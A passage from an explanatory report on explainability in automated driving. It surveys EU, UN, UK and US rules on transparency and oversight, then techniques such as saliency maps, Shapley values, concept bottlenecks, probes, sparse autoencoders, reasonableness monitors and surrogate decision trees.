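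For systems that qualify, Article 13 requires enough transparency for the deployer, here the traffic authority, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and who are aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 15 requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life.

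This includes much of what the tests above require, but without the numbers. Article 14 does not specify how quickly the stop has to work. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis by Walke and colleagues that found the Act too abstract to yield specific measures of explainability. Technical standards may supply some of these measures later.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Traffic management is in the stand-alone group.

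Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* (2026) excludes the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which covers road traffic. The law firm Steptoe reads the exception the same way. A driver held at a red light by an AI signal controller therefore can't use Article 86 to ask why, although the traffic authority must be able to interpret what the controller is doing.

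A driver who receives a camera fine is in a less certain position. Detecting offences differs from managing traffic safely, so the exception may not apply to the camera. But Article 86 covers only uses listed in Annex III, and no entry plainly includes ordinary traffic fines. The driver may have a better chance under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, the AI Act's right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one. The GDPR's right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so an authority might argue that it does not cover a fine that a person has reviewed, even as hastily as the mistaken Baltimore ticket was. If the police issue the fine, an EU directive on law-enforcement data may apply instead.

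Article 2 of the AI Act exempts cars from nearly all of these duties, so Articles 13, 14 and 86 do not apply directly to a car's driving system. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles already require stored data about the system's operation. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for Level 3 features, requires a record of events such as activation and requests for the driver to take over. That record helps establish whether the human or the system was driving, but it contains little about why the system acted as it did.

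#### The new UN regulation

After the vote that UN News reported in June 2026, the new global rules still had to pass an objection period. In its official notice, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying treaty six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. A country can also accept the regulation but decline to apply it from that date.

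The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, but CTV News reported that it does not cover driver assistance. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case and a company-wide safety management system as the basis of the regulation. A parallel text, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, also requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, followed by monitoring after the vehicles enter service. This monitoring is most relevant to robustness over time, because a safety case can become outdated as streets and software change.

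A safety case explains why a manufacturer believes the whole system is safe, but not why one car waited or failed to brake, so an investigator also needs the data record. A May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would make the parallel text require images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. That window would have covered the whole sequence in Tempe, but images alone, like Cruise's video, do not show how the software classified what it detected.

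#### The United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system to authorise self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. Its safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and if the design relies on a person to take over, that person must receive a timely demand to do so. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame, and makes it an offence for companies to give false or misleading safety information. The government plans to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

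Omeiza quotes a recommendation from the National Physical Laboratory that the Law Commission included in an early consultation paper for the law. The laboratory recommended that investigators should be able to interrogate an automated system after an incident, that its decisions "must be explainable", and that it should store key data from before, during and after an accident. The Act gives regulators and inspectors strong powers to obtain information, but it gives passengers and injured pedestrians no general right to have a car's decision explained. Omeiza criticises the consultation paper for not specifying what kind of explanation each group should receive, and the Act does not specify this either.

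#### The United States

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. The agency's main rule specific to automation, a 2021 standing order, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. Since a 2025 amendment, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes. Cruise filed its incomplete reports under this order. The order requires an account of what happened, but not an analysis of what the software perceived or why it acted as it did.

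California goes further on both records and control. Its Vehicle Code requires automated vehicles approved for public use to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, requires driverless vehicles from 1 July 2026 to have a two-way voice link through which emergency workers can reach a remote human operator. Under the same law, emergency officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

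This law comes closest to meeting the control test above, because it specifies who may give the instruction and sets a time limit. But the two-minute limit applies only to the company's order to its fleet. The law does not set the share of cars that must have left by then, so a company could meet its deadline while one of its cars was still blocking a fire engine.

#### A voluntary standard for transparency

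In 2021, IEEE, an international engineering association, published IEEE 7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. According to Omeiza, it aims to set objective measures of transparency so that people can understand why and how a system behaved. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, the general public, certifiers and accident investigators. A manufacturer can therefore aim for a high level for investigators and a low one for passengers, which suits their different needs better than a single score would.

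At the lower levels, users have manuals and training material. At the middle level, they can ask the system why it has just done something, and at a higher level, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. A higher level is not always more useful. In Omeiza's quiz, the group that received "what if" explanations had the lowest average score, 15.5, although its members read prepared captions and could not ask their own questions.

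## How can one find out what a driving model's decision depended on?

Several methods test what an end-to-end model's plan depended on without relying on a verbal explanation generated by the model. Most change part of the input or part of the network's internal state and check whether the planned path also changes.

Suppose the car at the green light is behind a van with its brake lights on, and a pedestrian is on the crossing. An engineer wants to know whether the car is waiting because of the van, the pedestrian or something else.

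### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of a camera image according to its importance for the network's output. The simplest kind uses gradients. If $y$ is the output, such as a steering angle, and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, the pixel's importance is

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The gradient for a pixel measures how strongly the output responds to a very small change in that pixel. It is fast to calculate, but it shows the effect of making a pedestrian slightly brighter, not of removing her. If the network already detects her with very high confidence, the small change may have no effect, and the map may mark her as unimportant even though the car would start driving if she were removed from the image.

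Other heat maps display attention weights, which some networks calculate as part of their normal operation. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network of this kind to steer from a single front camera. It divides the image into 200 cells and gives cell $i$ at time $t$ the weight

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(e_{t,i})}{\sum_{j=1}^{200} \exp(e_{t,j})},$$

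where $e_{t,i}$ is a score based on the cell's content and the network's memory of earlier frames. The weights add up to 1, and the network multiplies the contents of each cell by its weight before it calculates the steering. A cell with a weight near zero therefore has almost no influence. A cell with a large weight may not have any either, because later layers can ignore it. The network might give weight to bushes, for example, because road signs often stand in that part of the image.

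Kim and Canny therefore tested the highlighted regions. They scattered 500 random points over a series of frames, with more points where attention was high, and grouped nearby points into blobs. Then they blacked out one blob at a time, ran the network again and deleted the blob from the map if the steering did not become less accurate. This removed 62% of the blobs in one dataset and 58% in another, so most of what the original maps highlighted had made no difference to the steering. Adding attention did not make the steering less accurate. On one dataset, the best version had an average steering error of 2.44 degrees, compared with 2.54 for a similar network without attention.

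The test can also give misleading results. A road with a black shape on it is unlike anything in the training data, so the steering may change because of the shape and not because of what it hides. Blacking out one blob at a time can also miss redundant causes. If either lane line is enough to steer by, blacking out one doesn't change the steering, and the procedure deletes both from the map. Kim and Canny's recordings were mostly of motorway driving in clear daylight, and they left out all frames in which the car was stationary, so their maps can't explain why a car waits.

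In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys the network's ability to recognise anything, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. Plain gradient maps did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, which lets only positive signals pass back through the network, barely changed. They still showed sharp outlines of the object in the picture, much as an edge detector would.

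These were image classifiers, but the result raises a serious concern for driving models too. An edge detector applied to a street scene will outline lane markings, cars and pedestrians, which is what an engineer hopes to see.

GTRS, a newer end-to-end model that scores many candidate paths and picks the best, has a similar problem. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, traced its scores back to the camera image and found that the structure of its image-processing layers tends to produce high values in the centre of the image. The vehicle ahead is often there too, so this artefact could easily be mistaken for an explanation. They also point out that a heat map cannot highlight some influences, such as the weather or the car's own speed, because they have no particular place in the image.

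### Shapley values

Unlike a heat map, Shapley values measure how much of a decision is due to each cause. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the model's inputs, and the winnings are its output.

Suppose the engineer runs a model on four versions of the scene and records how hard it brakes.

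| Pedestrian | Van | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0 |
| Present | Absent | 4 |
| Absent | Present | 3 |
| Present | Present | 5 |

Adding the pedestrian to an empty road increases braking by 4, and adding her when the van is already there increases it by 2. Her Shapley value is the average of the two:

$$\phi_{\text{pedestrian}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(4-0)+(5-3)\big] = 3.$$

$$\phi_{\text{van}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3-0)+(5-4)\big] = 2.$$

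The values add up to 5, the total braking. For a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The formula averages the effect of adding input $i$ over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

Shapley values can mislead an investigator when either of two inputs is enough to cause the decision. Suppose the model brakes at 5 m/s² when the pedestrian, the van or both are present, and not at all when neither is. Each then gets a Shapley value of 2.5, which suggests that the car would have braked half as hard without the pedestrian. It would have braked just as hard, because the van was still there. The four measurements show this directly, so with so few inputs it is better to report them than the Shapley values.

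Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so software has to estimate the values from a sample of them. The engineer also has to decide what "absent" means. The model may respond differently depending on whether she covers the pedestrian with a grey patch, blurs the pedestrian or paints in the road behind.

Shapley values have been most informative when researchers averaged them over many scenes. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) applied a variant to models that predict where road users will go. On standard benchmarks, the models used only the past path of the road user whose movement they were predicting, and no information about others nearby. The designers of such models had partly credited their success to reasoning about interactions.

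Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, used a different calculation to separate the influences on a planner that receives a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight on). They combined each of 9,000 images with three instructions and two motion histories, and measured how much the planner's internal features varied with each input. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. The planner therefore does use the image, but the remaining two-thirds of the variation came from the instruction and the motion history alone. These shares depend on the combinations tested and would differ in ordinary driving, where the instruction rarely changes.

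### Naming the objects behind an action

Passengers and investigators think in terms of objects rather than pixels. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced BDD-OIA, a dataset for training models that name the objects behind an action. It contains 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets. Paid online workers labeled each clip with the possible actions (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and with reasons from a list of 21, such as "traffic light is green" or "obstacle: person".

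Their network finds objects in the last frame of the clip, selects the ten that seem most relevant to driving, and outputs actions and reasons together. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_A + \lambda \mathcal{L}_E,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_A$ is the error on actions, $\mathcal{L}_E$ is the error on reasons, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reasons count. Xu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of the model's answers that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of the correct answers that it gives):

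$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Training on reasons raised the F1 score for actions from 0.675, when the reasons had no weight in training, to 0.734, when they had the same weight as the actions. The F1 score for the reasons was only 0.422. A model would score 0.40 if it gave two reasons, one of them correct, when the workers had listed three.

Even a perfect score would not show that the reasons were faithful. The workers labelled what a sensible driver would respond to, so the score measures agreement with them and not with the cause of the model's decision. Two of Xu and colleagues' comparisons suggest that a network can agree with the workers without giving the cause of its decision. When they trained the network only on reasons, so that it never learned to choose an action, it scored 0.418 on reasons, almost as much as before. When they replaced the ten selected objects with ten random ones,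 the score for reasons fell only to 0.413. The boxes the network draws around "action-inducing" objects therefore contribute little to the reasons it gives.

The labels also have faults. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a BDD-OIA image labeled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing labels, which reduced the training set from 16,082 images to 7,946.

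In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier models for producing reasons without any information about the decision they were supposed to explain. In their model, the part that produces reasons also receives the probabilities of the four actions. They also propose a joint F1 score, which counts an answer as correct only if both the action and the reason are right, and list 33 action-reason pairs that make sense together.

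Giving a model the decision it has to explain should prevent it from saying that the car stopped "because the road is clear". But the model still may not know what caused the decision, and may only become better at finding a reason that fits. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Natraj and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen with a separate explaining model. If a faulty car stops whenever it rains, the explaining model may learn to give a red light as the reason because people prefer that explanation.

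### Forcing the decision through named concepts

A concept bottleneck connects the reasons to the decision by design. One part of the network, $g$, turns the image $x$ into scores for concepts that people have named, and a second part, $f$, chooses the action $a$ from those scores alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad a = f(\hat{c}).$$

For the car at the green light, the scores might be 0.95 for "pedestrian on crossing", 0.90 for "vehicle stopped ahead" and 0.02 for "red light". The engineer can set the first score to zero and recalculate the action. If the result is still to wait, the stopped van was enough to stop the car. This test would not work on Xu and colleagues' network, which outputs actions and reasons in parallel, so changing a reason has no effect on the action.

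Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), but an earlier driving system called DeepDriving had a similar structure. It estimated quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, and a simple controller calculated the steering from them. According to Kim and Canny, who were presenting a rival method, this intermediate step made control at least 40% less accurate. The loss of accuracy may be smaller now. In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues reported that a model with a layer of named concepts predicted driving commands about as well as one that used ordinary visual features.

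A bottleneck guarantees that the decision depends on the scores, but not that the scores mean what their names suggest. The "pedestrian" score might respond to the stripes of a crossing if most pedestrians in the training images were on crossings. The scores can also carry hidden information. If "pedestrian" tends to be 0.91 on wet roads and 0.94 on dry ones, $f$ can learn to use the difference, and the decision then depends on the weather although weather is not one of the concepts. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 prevents this but discards the network's uncertainty about whether anyone is there. The car also cannot respond to a fallen branch if the list has no concept for one.

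### Changing the picture until the decision changes

A counterfactual image answers the investigator's "what if" question with a picture. The software searches for the smallest realistic change to the scene that would reverse the decision. A typical search minimises

$$L\big(f(G(z')),\, a'\big) + \lambda\, d(z, z').$$

Here $G$ is a network that generates images from a code, $z$ is the code for the original scene, and $z'$ is the code for the altered one. The first term is small when the driving model $f$ outputs the opposite action $a'$, and the second is small when the scene has changed little. The generator is essential because software that could change pixels freely would usually find a noise pattern that reverses the decision but is invisible to people.

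STEEX, by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), keeps the layout of the scene fixed and changes the appearance of regions within it, so it can turn a green light red but can't move a van. OCTET, by Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), represents the scene as separate objects, so it can also change their positions. Both let the user restrict the changes to, for example, the traffic lights or other vehicles.

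Changes other than the smallest one may also alter the model's decision. A search might get the waiting car to move by removing the pedestrian, when a slightly larger change to the van would also have worked. An engineer who sees only one altered picture could conclude that the van didn't matter, so the software should show several.

Gagvani and colleagues instead chose the image changes first and then observed how the planner responded. An object detector and a language model proposed edits that suited each scene, such as adding pedestrians only where there was a crosswalk, and an image-editing model made them. The car's motion history and route instruction stayed the same. In one example, changing green lights to red changed the plan from driving on to stopping. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path.

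Editing the image gives more direct evidence than a heat map, because the engineer knows what has changed and can see the new plan. But when the editing model repaints a traffic light, it may also alter the shadows or the road texture, and Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect edits can lead to the wrong conclusion.

### When a model learns the wrong cue

A model trained to imitate human drivers can learn to respond to something that accompanies braking but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls this causal confusion and gives the example of a camera that can see a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict the braking in the recordings almost perfectly from this light without learning anything about pedestrians. When the network drives the car itself, the light comes on only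 after the car has braked, so it cannot trigger the braking. A network trained with the dashboard covered would drive better, even though it had less information.

Tests on recorded drives can't reveal the fault, because the dashboard light and the braking always occur together in the recordings. A heat map might reveal it by highlighting the dashboard. Other misleading cues are harder to see. In recordings, a stationary car is usually still stationary a moment later, so a network may learn to keep the car stopped because its speed is zero. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana et al., 2019) calls this the inertia problem. It could also explain the wait at the green light, but an engineer who edits only the camera image will miss it, so she has to change the recorded speed as well.

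In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for misleading cues that simulated driving models rely on. Some of the models were trained by imitation and some by trial and error. The researchers removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 traffic scenes. When no other vehicles remained, the models left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though removing vehicles should make driving easier. Training on more scenes reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

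Jeon and colleagues conclude that the models partly relied on other vehicles in a spurious way, perhaps by using them as a guide to where the road goes. But the models may also have failed because empty roads were rare in the training data and therefore unfamiliar. To distinguish these explanations, one could train on more empty roads and then test whether moving an irrelevant vehicle still changes the planned path.

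### Looking inside current models

The newest studies examine the network's internal numbers as well as its inputs and outputs. A single number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites these numbers as a list of features, only some of which can be active at once:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

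The vector $x$ holds the original numbers, TopK keeps the $k$ largest results, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Researchers then look at the scenes where a feature is most active and try to determine what it represents.

Gagvani and colleagues found four groups of features in their planner, one each for left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. They could identify the route instruction from these groups with 98.3% accuracy. The high accuracy is less impressive because the planner receives the instruction as an input and does not have to work it out from the scene.

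Their test of individual features is more informative. They identified the features that responded most to an added red light, stop sign or pedestrian, then changed each feature directly and measured the effect on braking. The directions of the two effects matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing if both directions were equally common. The correlation between the two effects was 0.172, so a feature's response to the image accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. An engineer who saw a feature respond to a stop sign would therefore have little reason to assume that it made the car brake.

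Motzkus and Bernhard measured influence on GTRS's scores, which makes their results easier to interpret. GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each quality of a path, such as avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and making progress. To find the influence of feature $i$ on head $h$, they replaced the feature's value with its average $\bar{z}_i$ and calculated

$$I_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big|f_h(z) - f_h\big(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i)}\big)\big|\Big],$$

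the average change in the score. Since this takes a new calculation for every feature, they used gradients first to pick the most promising candidates.

Some features were active when a car was ahead. They influenced the collision scores much more for paths that would hit that car than for safe paths, as they should. But one of them also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard think the model has learned that a car close in front often means a traffic light is nearby, which would be a mild case of causal confusion. It did little harm on their benchmark, where the model already scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights. Testing whether it is dangerous would require scenes where the two cues conflict, such as a red light with no car ahead.

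The same study found that a second planner, iPad, had not learned to use its rear camera. Removing that camera's image changed none of the features, and there was no measurable gradient from the output to the camera. A buyer therefore can't assume that a car with a rear camera checks behind before changing lanes.

Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features that seemed to have a bad influence on GTRS. Its overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Adding the autoencoder had lowered the score from 0.524, so the gain over the original model is about 0.07. The altered model stayed on the road more often and caused fewer collisions, but made less progress. This shows that the three features affected its driving, but not what they represent. They were picked for their influence on the scores, not for a known meaning.

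A probe tests whether a network's internal numbers contain one particular piece of information. Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from their models' internal numbers which of 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, each nearby vehicle would be in one to four seconds later. For the imitation model, the signal for a vehicle it was about to hit became clear only in the last second before the crash. Uber's software in Tempe was about as late in predicting that the pedestrian would enter the car's path. But the sample included only cases that ended in a collision. It left out any in which the model detected the danger earlier and braked, so the result can't show how late detection usually is. The squares are also several lanes wide, so the probe can't always distinguish a car in the same lane from one in the next.

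A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, Jeon and colleagues changed the internal numbers for another vehicle so that its predicted position moved, then checked whether the model's plan for its own car also changed. It did in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the model trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for a third model that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. This is good evidence that the predictions often influence the plan. However, the researchers read the plan with a second probe and did not let the car drive on with the altered numbers, so they did not establish how often the car would have behaved differently.

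## Can rules and background knowledge make a system explainable by design?

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules, facts or logic, so that a person can read the steps in at least part of each decision. It should therefore need less investigation after training, such as erasing pedestrians from images or altering the network's internal numbers.

Gilpin and Ilievski describe two ways to build such a system. In the first, which they call translate-and-reason, a neural network turns the scene into symbols, which rules or database queries then process. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021) applies hand-written commonsense rules to driving in this way. For example, if an object suddenly enters the car's lane, the car changes lanes if possible and otherwise brakes. For the car at the green light, the facts might be "light is green" and "pedestrian on crossing", and the rule might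 be "go on green unless someone is on the crossing". The explanation is the rule and the facts that triggered it. An engineer can delete "pedestrian on crossing" and see at once whether the car would go.

In adapt-and-reason, engineers train a language model further on background knowledge, and the model then reasons by itself. Gilpin and Ilievski report that a model trained on both commonsense and driving knowledge did best on unfamiliar questions about causes in traffic, while the same model without this training did worst. But the training stores the knowledge in the network's weights, so nobody can look up which fact produced an answer.

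Only translate-and-reason makes the reasoning readable, and that reasoning depends entirely on the translation. If the network misses a pedestrian, the rules cannot take her into account. The system will then drive at her and explain that the light was green and the crossing was clear, which is faithful to its reasoning but wrong about the crossing.

### Letting the car's parts check one another

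One answer to this objection is to compare several sources of information. Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, places a "reasonableness monitor" around each part of the car, which checks the part's output against commonsense rules. A person crossing the street passes the check. A street light crossing the street fails, because heavy inanimate objects don't move by themselves. (A street light on the back of a lorry would presumably fail too.)

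When the parts conflict, a program called the synthesizer decides which of them to trust. It has an ordered list of priorities: passenger safety, the passenger's feeling of safety, comfort and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first. It requires the car to keep a steady speed and direction and to avoid threats, which the program defines as

$$\text{threat}(x) \iff \text{moving}(x) \land \text{near}(x) \land \text{large}(x).$$

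Gilpin demonstrated the monitor on a simulation of the Tempe crash, in which the camera and the LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances, produced different descriptions of the same object.

| Part | Its report | The monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | A vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object by turns, all in the same place | Unreasonable, so discount it |
| LiDAR | A large moving object | Reasonable, so avoid the object |
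| Steering, brakes and power | Moving fast and straight ahead | Reasonable, so proceed |

The synthesizer found that the LiDAR's object met all three conditions for a threat, so it relied on the LiDAR rather than the camera and recommended that the car veer and slow down. Its written explanation gave three reasons: the camera's labels were inconsistent, the LiDAR data strongly supported avoiding the object, and the car was going too fast to stop suddenly. This explanation is faithful to the synthesizer's decision because it consists of the rules and facts the synthesizer used. It does not explain why the camera's network kept changing its labels.

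The demonstration shows how the method works but is weak evidence that it would have prevented the crash. Gilpin already knew what had gone wrong, supplied the camera's changing labels, and adjusted the LiDAR readings by hand because the simulator could not show a pedestrian with a bicycle.

A larger test used 18,538 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Gilpin altered about half of them, by swapping the label or slightly changing the object's size, and measured how well the monitor distinguished these from the rest.

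| Method | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every part's errors | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always trust the same part | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Give priority to threats | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The percentages are shares of all objects. Since half the objects were altered, the best method missed about 3.4% of the errors and raised false alarms for about 9.6% of the correct objects. The false alarms would be a problem on a real road, where errors are much rarer. If 1% of 10,000 objects had errors and these rates stayed the same, the monitor would find 97 of the 100 errors but also raise about 950 false alarms.

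A monitor can raise a correct alarm and still recommend the wrong action. In one example, Gilpin changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone". The monitor correctly flagged the object as too tall for a cone, but its message ended with "Ignoring objects detected to the right." A car that followed this instruction would ignore a real person because of a wrong label. Gilpin writes elsewhere in the thesis that the car should discount a part's mistaken output without disregarding it completely, since something is still there. The priorities also leave out people outside the car, who appear in the rules only as possible threats to the passenger. Whether a small child counts as "large" depends on where the programmer sets the limit.

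Newer monitors check other kinds of consistency. In *DriveAgent* (2025), language-model programs compare the position of each object $i$ according to the LiDAR, $L_i$, with its position according to the camera, $C_i$:

$$\Delta_i(t) = \lVert L_i(t) - C_i(t) \rVert.$$

A large distance for one object suggests an error about that object, while large distances for many objects at once suggest a blurred or misaligned camera.

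*Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025) uses the behaviour of nearby vehicles to check the camera's labels, including the colour of traffic lights. If the camera labels a light red while cars are driving through it, one of the two observations is probably wrong. But such a program could wrongly infer that a green light is red when a car is waiting for a pedestrian, so the rule needs an exception for cars that have another reason to wait. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) treats commonsense in general as default rules with exceptions, but someone has to think of those exceptions.

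### How often detectors break simple rules

Neural networks do not reliably learn even simple rules from examples. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds 243 logical constraints to a dataset of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. A detector has to draw a box around each road user or traffic light and choose from 41 labels for what it is, what it is doing and where it is. Most of the constraints rule out pairs of labels. For instance, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives another example, that a traffic light cannot turn left. Together, the constraints allow only about one in 440,000 of the possible combinations of labels.

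Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only constraints that held for every correctly labelled box, leaving out rules that people sometimes break, such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings". Even so, more than 90% of the predictions of all six detectors they tested broke at least one constraint. More accurate detectors did not necessarily break fewer.

That figure includes omissions as well as contradictions such as a light labelled both red and green. The constraints require every box to be labelled as a road user or traffic light, and every road user to have a location. A detector that assigns a label only when it is very confident will often leave out one of these labels. This probably helps explain why the share of predictions with a violation rose to 99% when detectors had to be at least 90% confident in a label.

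The constraints can be used in two ways. Engineers can add a penalty for violations during training, or correct the detector's output afterwards. The penalty requires a version of logic that works with probabilities. One simple choice is to multiply them, so that a detector that gives a light a probability of 0.9 for red and 0.8 for green incurs a penalty of

$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72.$$

Training with a penalty for breaking constraints reduces violations but does not rule them out, while correcting the output guarantees that none remain. The best combination of the two raised a standard accuracy score from 30.78 to 31.81 out of 100, a small gain on a low score. The guarantee covers only whether the labels are consistent, not whether they are correct. The detector can still label a red light as green, because "green" on its own breaks no constraint.

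### Scoring paths on a cost map

Rules about labels don't explain why a planner chose one path over another. Some planners make this choice visible with a cost map, a grid of the road in which each square has a cost for each moment of the next few seconds. The planner generates many paths that the car could physically follow, adds up the cost of the squares on each, and takes the cheapest:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau} \sum_{t} C(x_t, y_t, t).$$

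In this formula, $\tau$ is a candidate path, $(x_t, y_t)$ is its position at time $t$, and $C$ is the cost there. Suppose waiting at the green light has a cost of 3 because of the delay, while driving on has a cost of 40 because the path runs through a high-cost patch on the crossing. An engineer can see the patch on a picture of the map, remove it and calculate whether the car would then drive on.

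In *End-to-End Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2019) trained a network to produce such a map from laser measurements and a road map. The training made the human driver's path score better than the alternatives. In tests on recorded drives, the planner's paths were further from the human drivers' paths than those of a network trained only to imitate human drivers, but they led to fewer collisions.

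The map faithfully explains why the planner chose this path over the others, because the planner uses nothing else to choose, but it does not explain where the costs came from. The network may have assigned a high cost to the crossing because it detected the pedestrian, or because crossings often had high costs in training. Zeng and colleagues' network also outputs the objects it has detected, but it calculates these alongside the map, so a box around the pedestrian does not prove that the pedestrian caused the high cost. Separate scores for collisions, traffic lights and progress, like those in GTRS, give the engineer a more specific reason, although GTRS's traffic-light score also responded to a car ahead.

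### Decision trees that imitate a planner

A surrogate is a simple model that engineers train to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one. A decision tree is an obvious candidate because people can read it as a series of questions, such as whether someone is on the crossing and, if not, whether the vehicle ahead is stationary. The answers lead to an action, and the path through the tree is the explanation.

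Omeiza used a tree-based model to explain driving actions. The model predicted the vehicle's action correctly in 75% of test cases, and was more accurate for stopping and moving than for changing lanes. In the other 25%, it predicted an action the vehicle did not take, so its reasoning could hardly explain what the vehicle did.

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of $N$ situations in which the tree $T$ and the planner $P$ choose the same action:

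$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[T(x_i) = P(x_i)\big].$$

Engineers can measure how faithfully a surrogate reproduces the original model, which Gilpin considers an advantage. But a surrogate with high overall fidelity can still disagree with the model in the cases that matter most. If emergencies make up 1% of the situations, a tree could disagree with the planner in every one of them and still score 99%. The two can also agree for different reasons. The planner may wait because of the van while the tree waits because of the pedestrian, and this difference can affect the score only if the test includes scenes with just the van or just the pedestrian.

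A bigger tree usually matches the planner more closely, but eventually it becomes too big for anyone to read. Gilpin describes DeepRED, a method that turns a deep network into a closely matching tree, and notes that these trees can be quite large and take a lot of time and memory to build.

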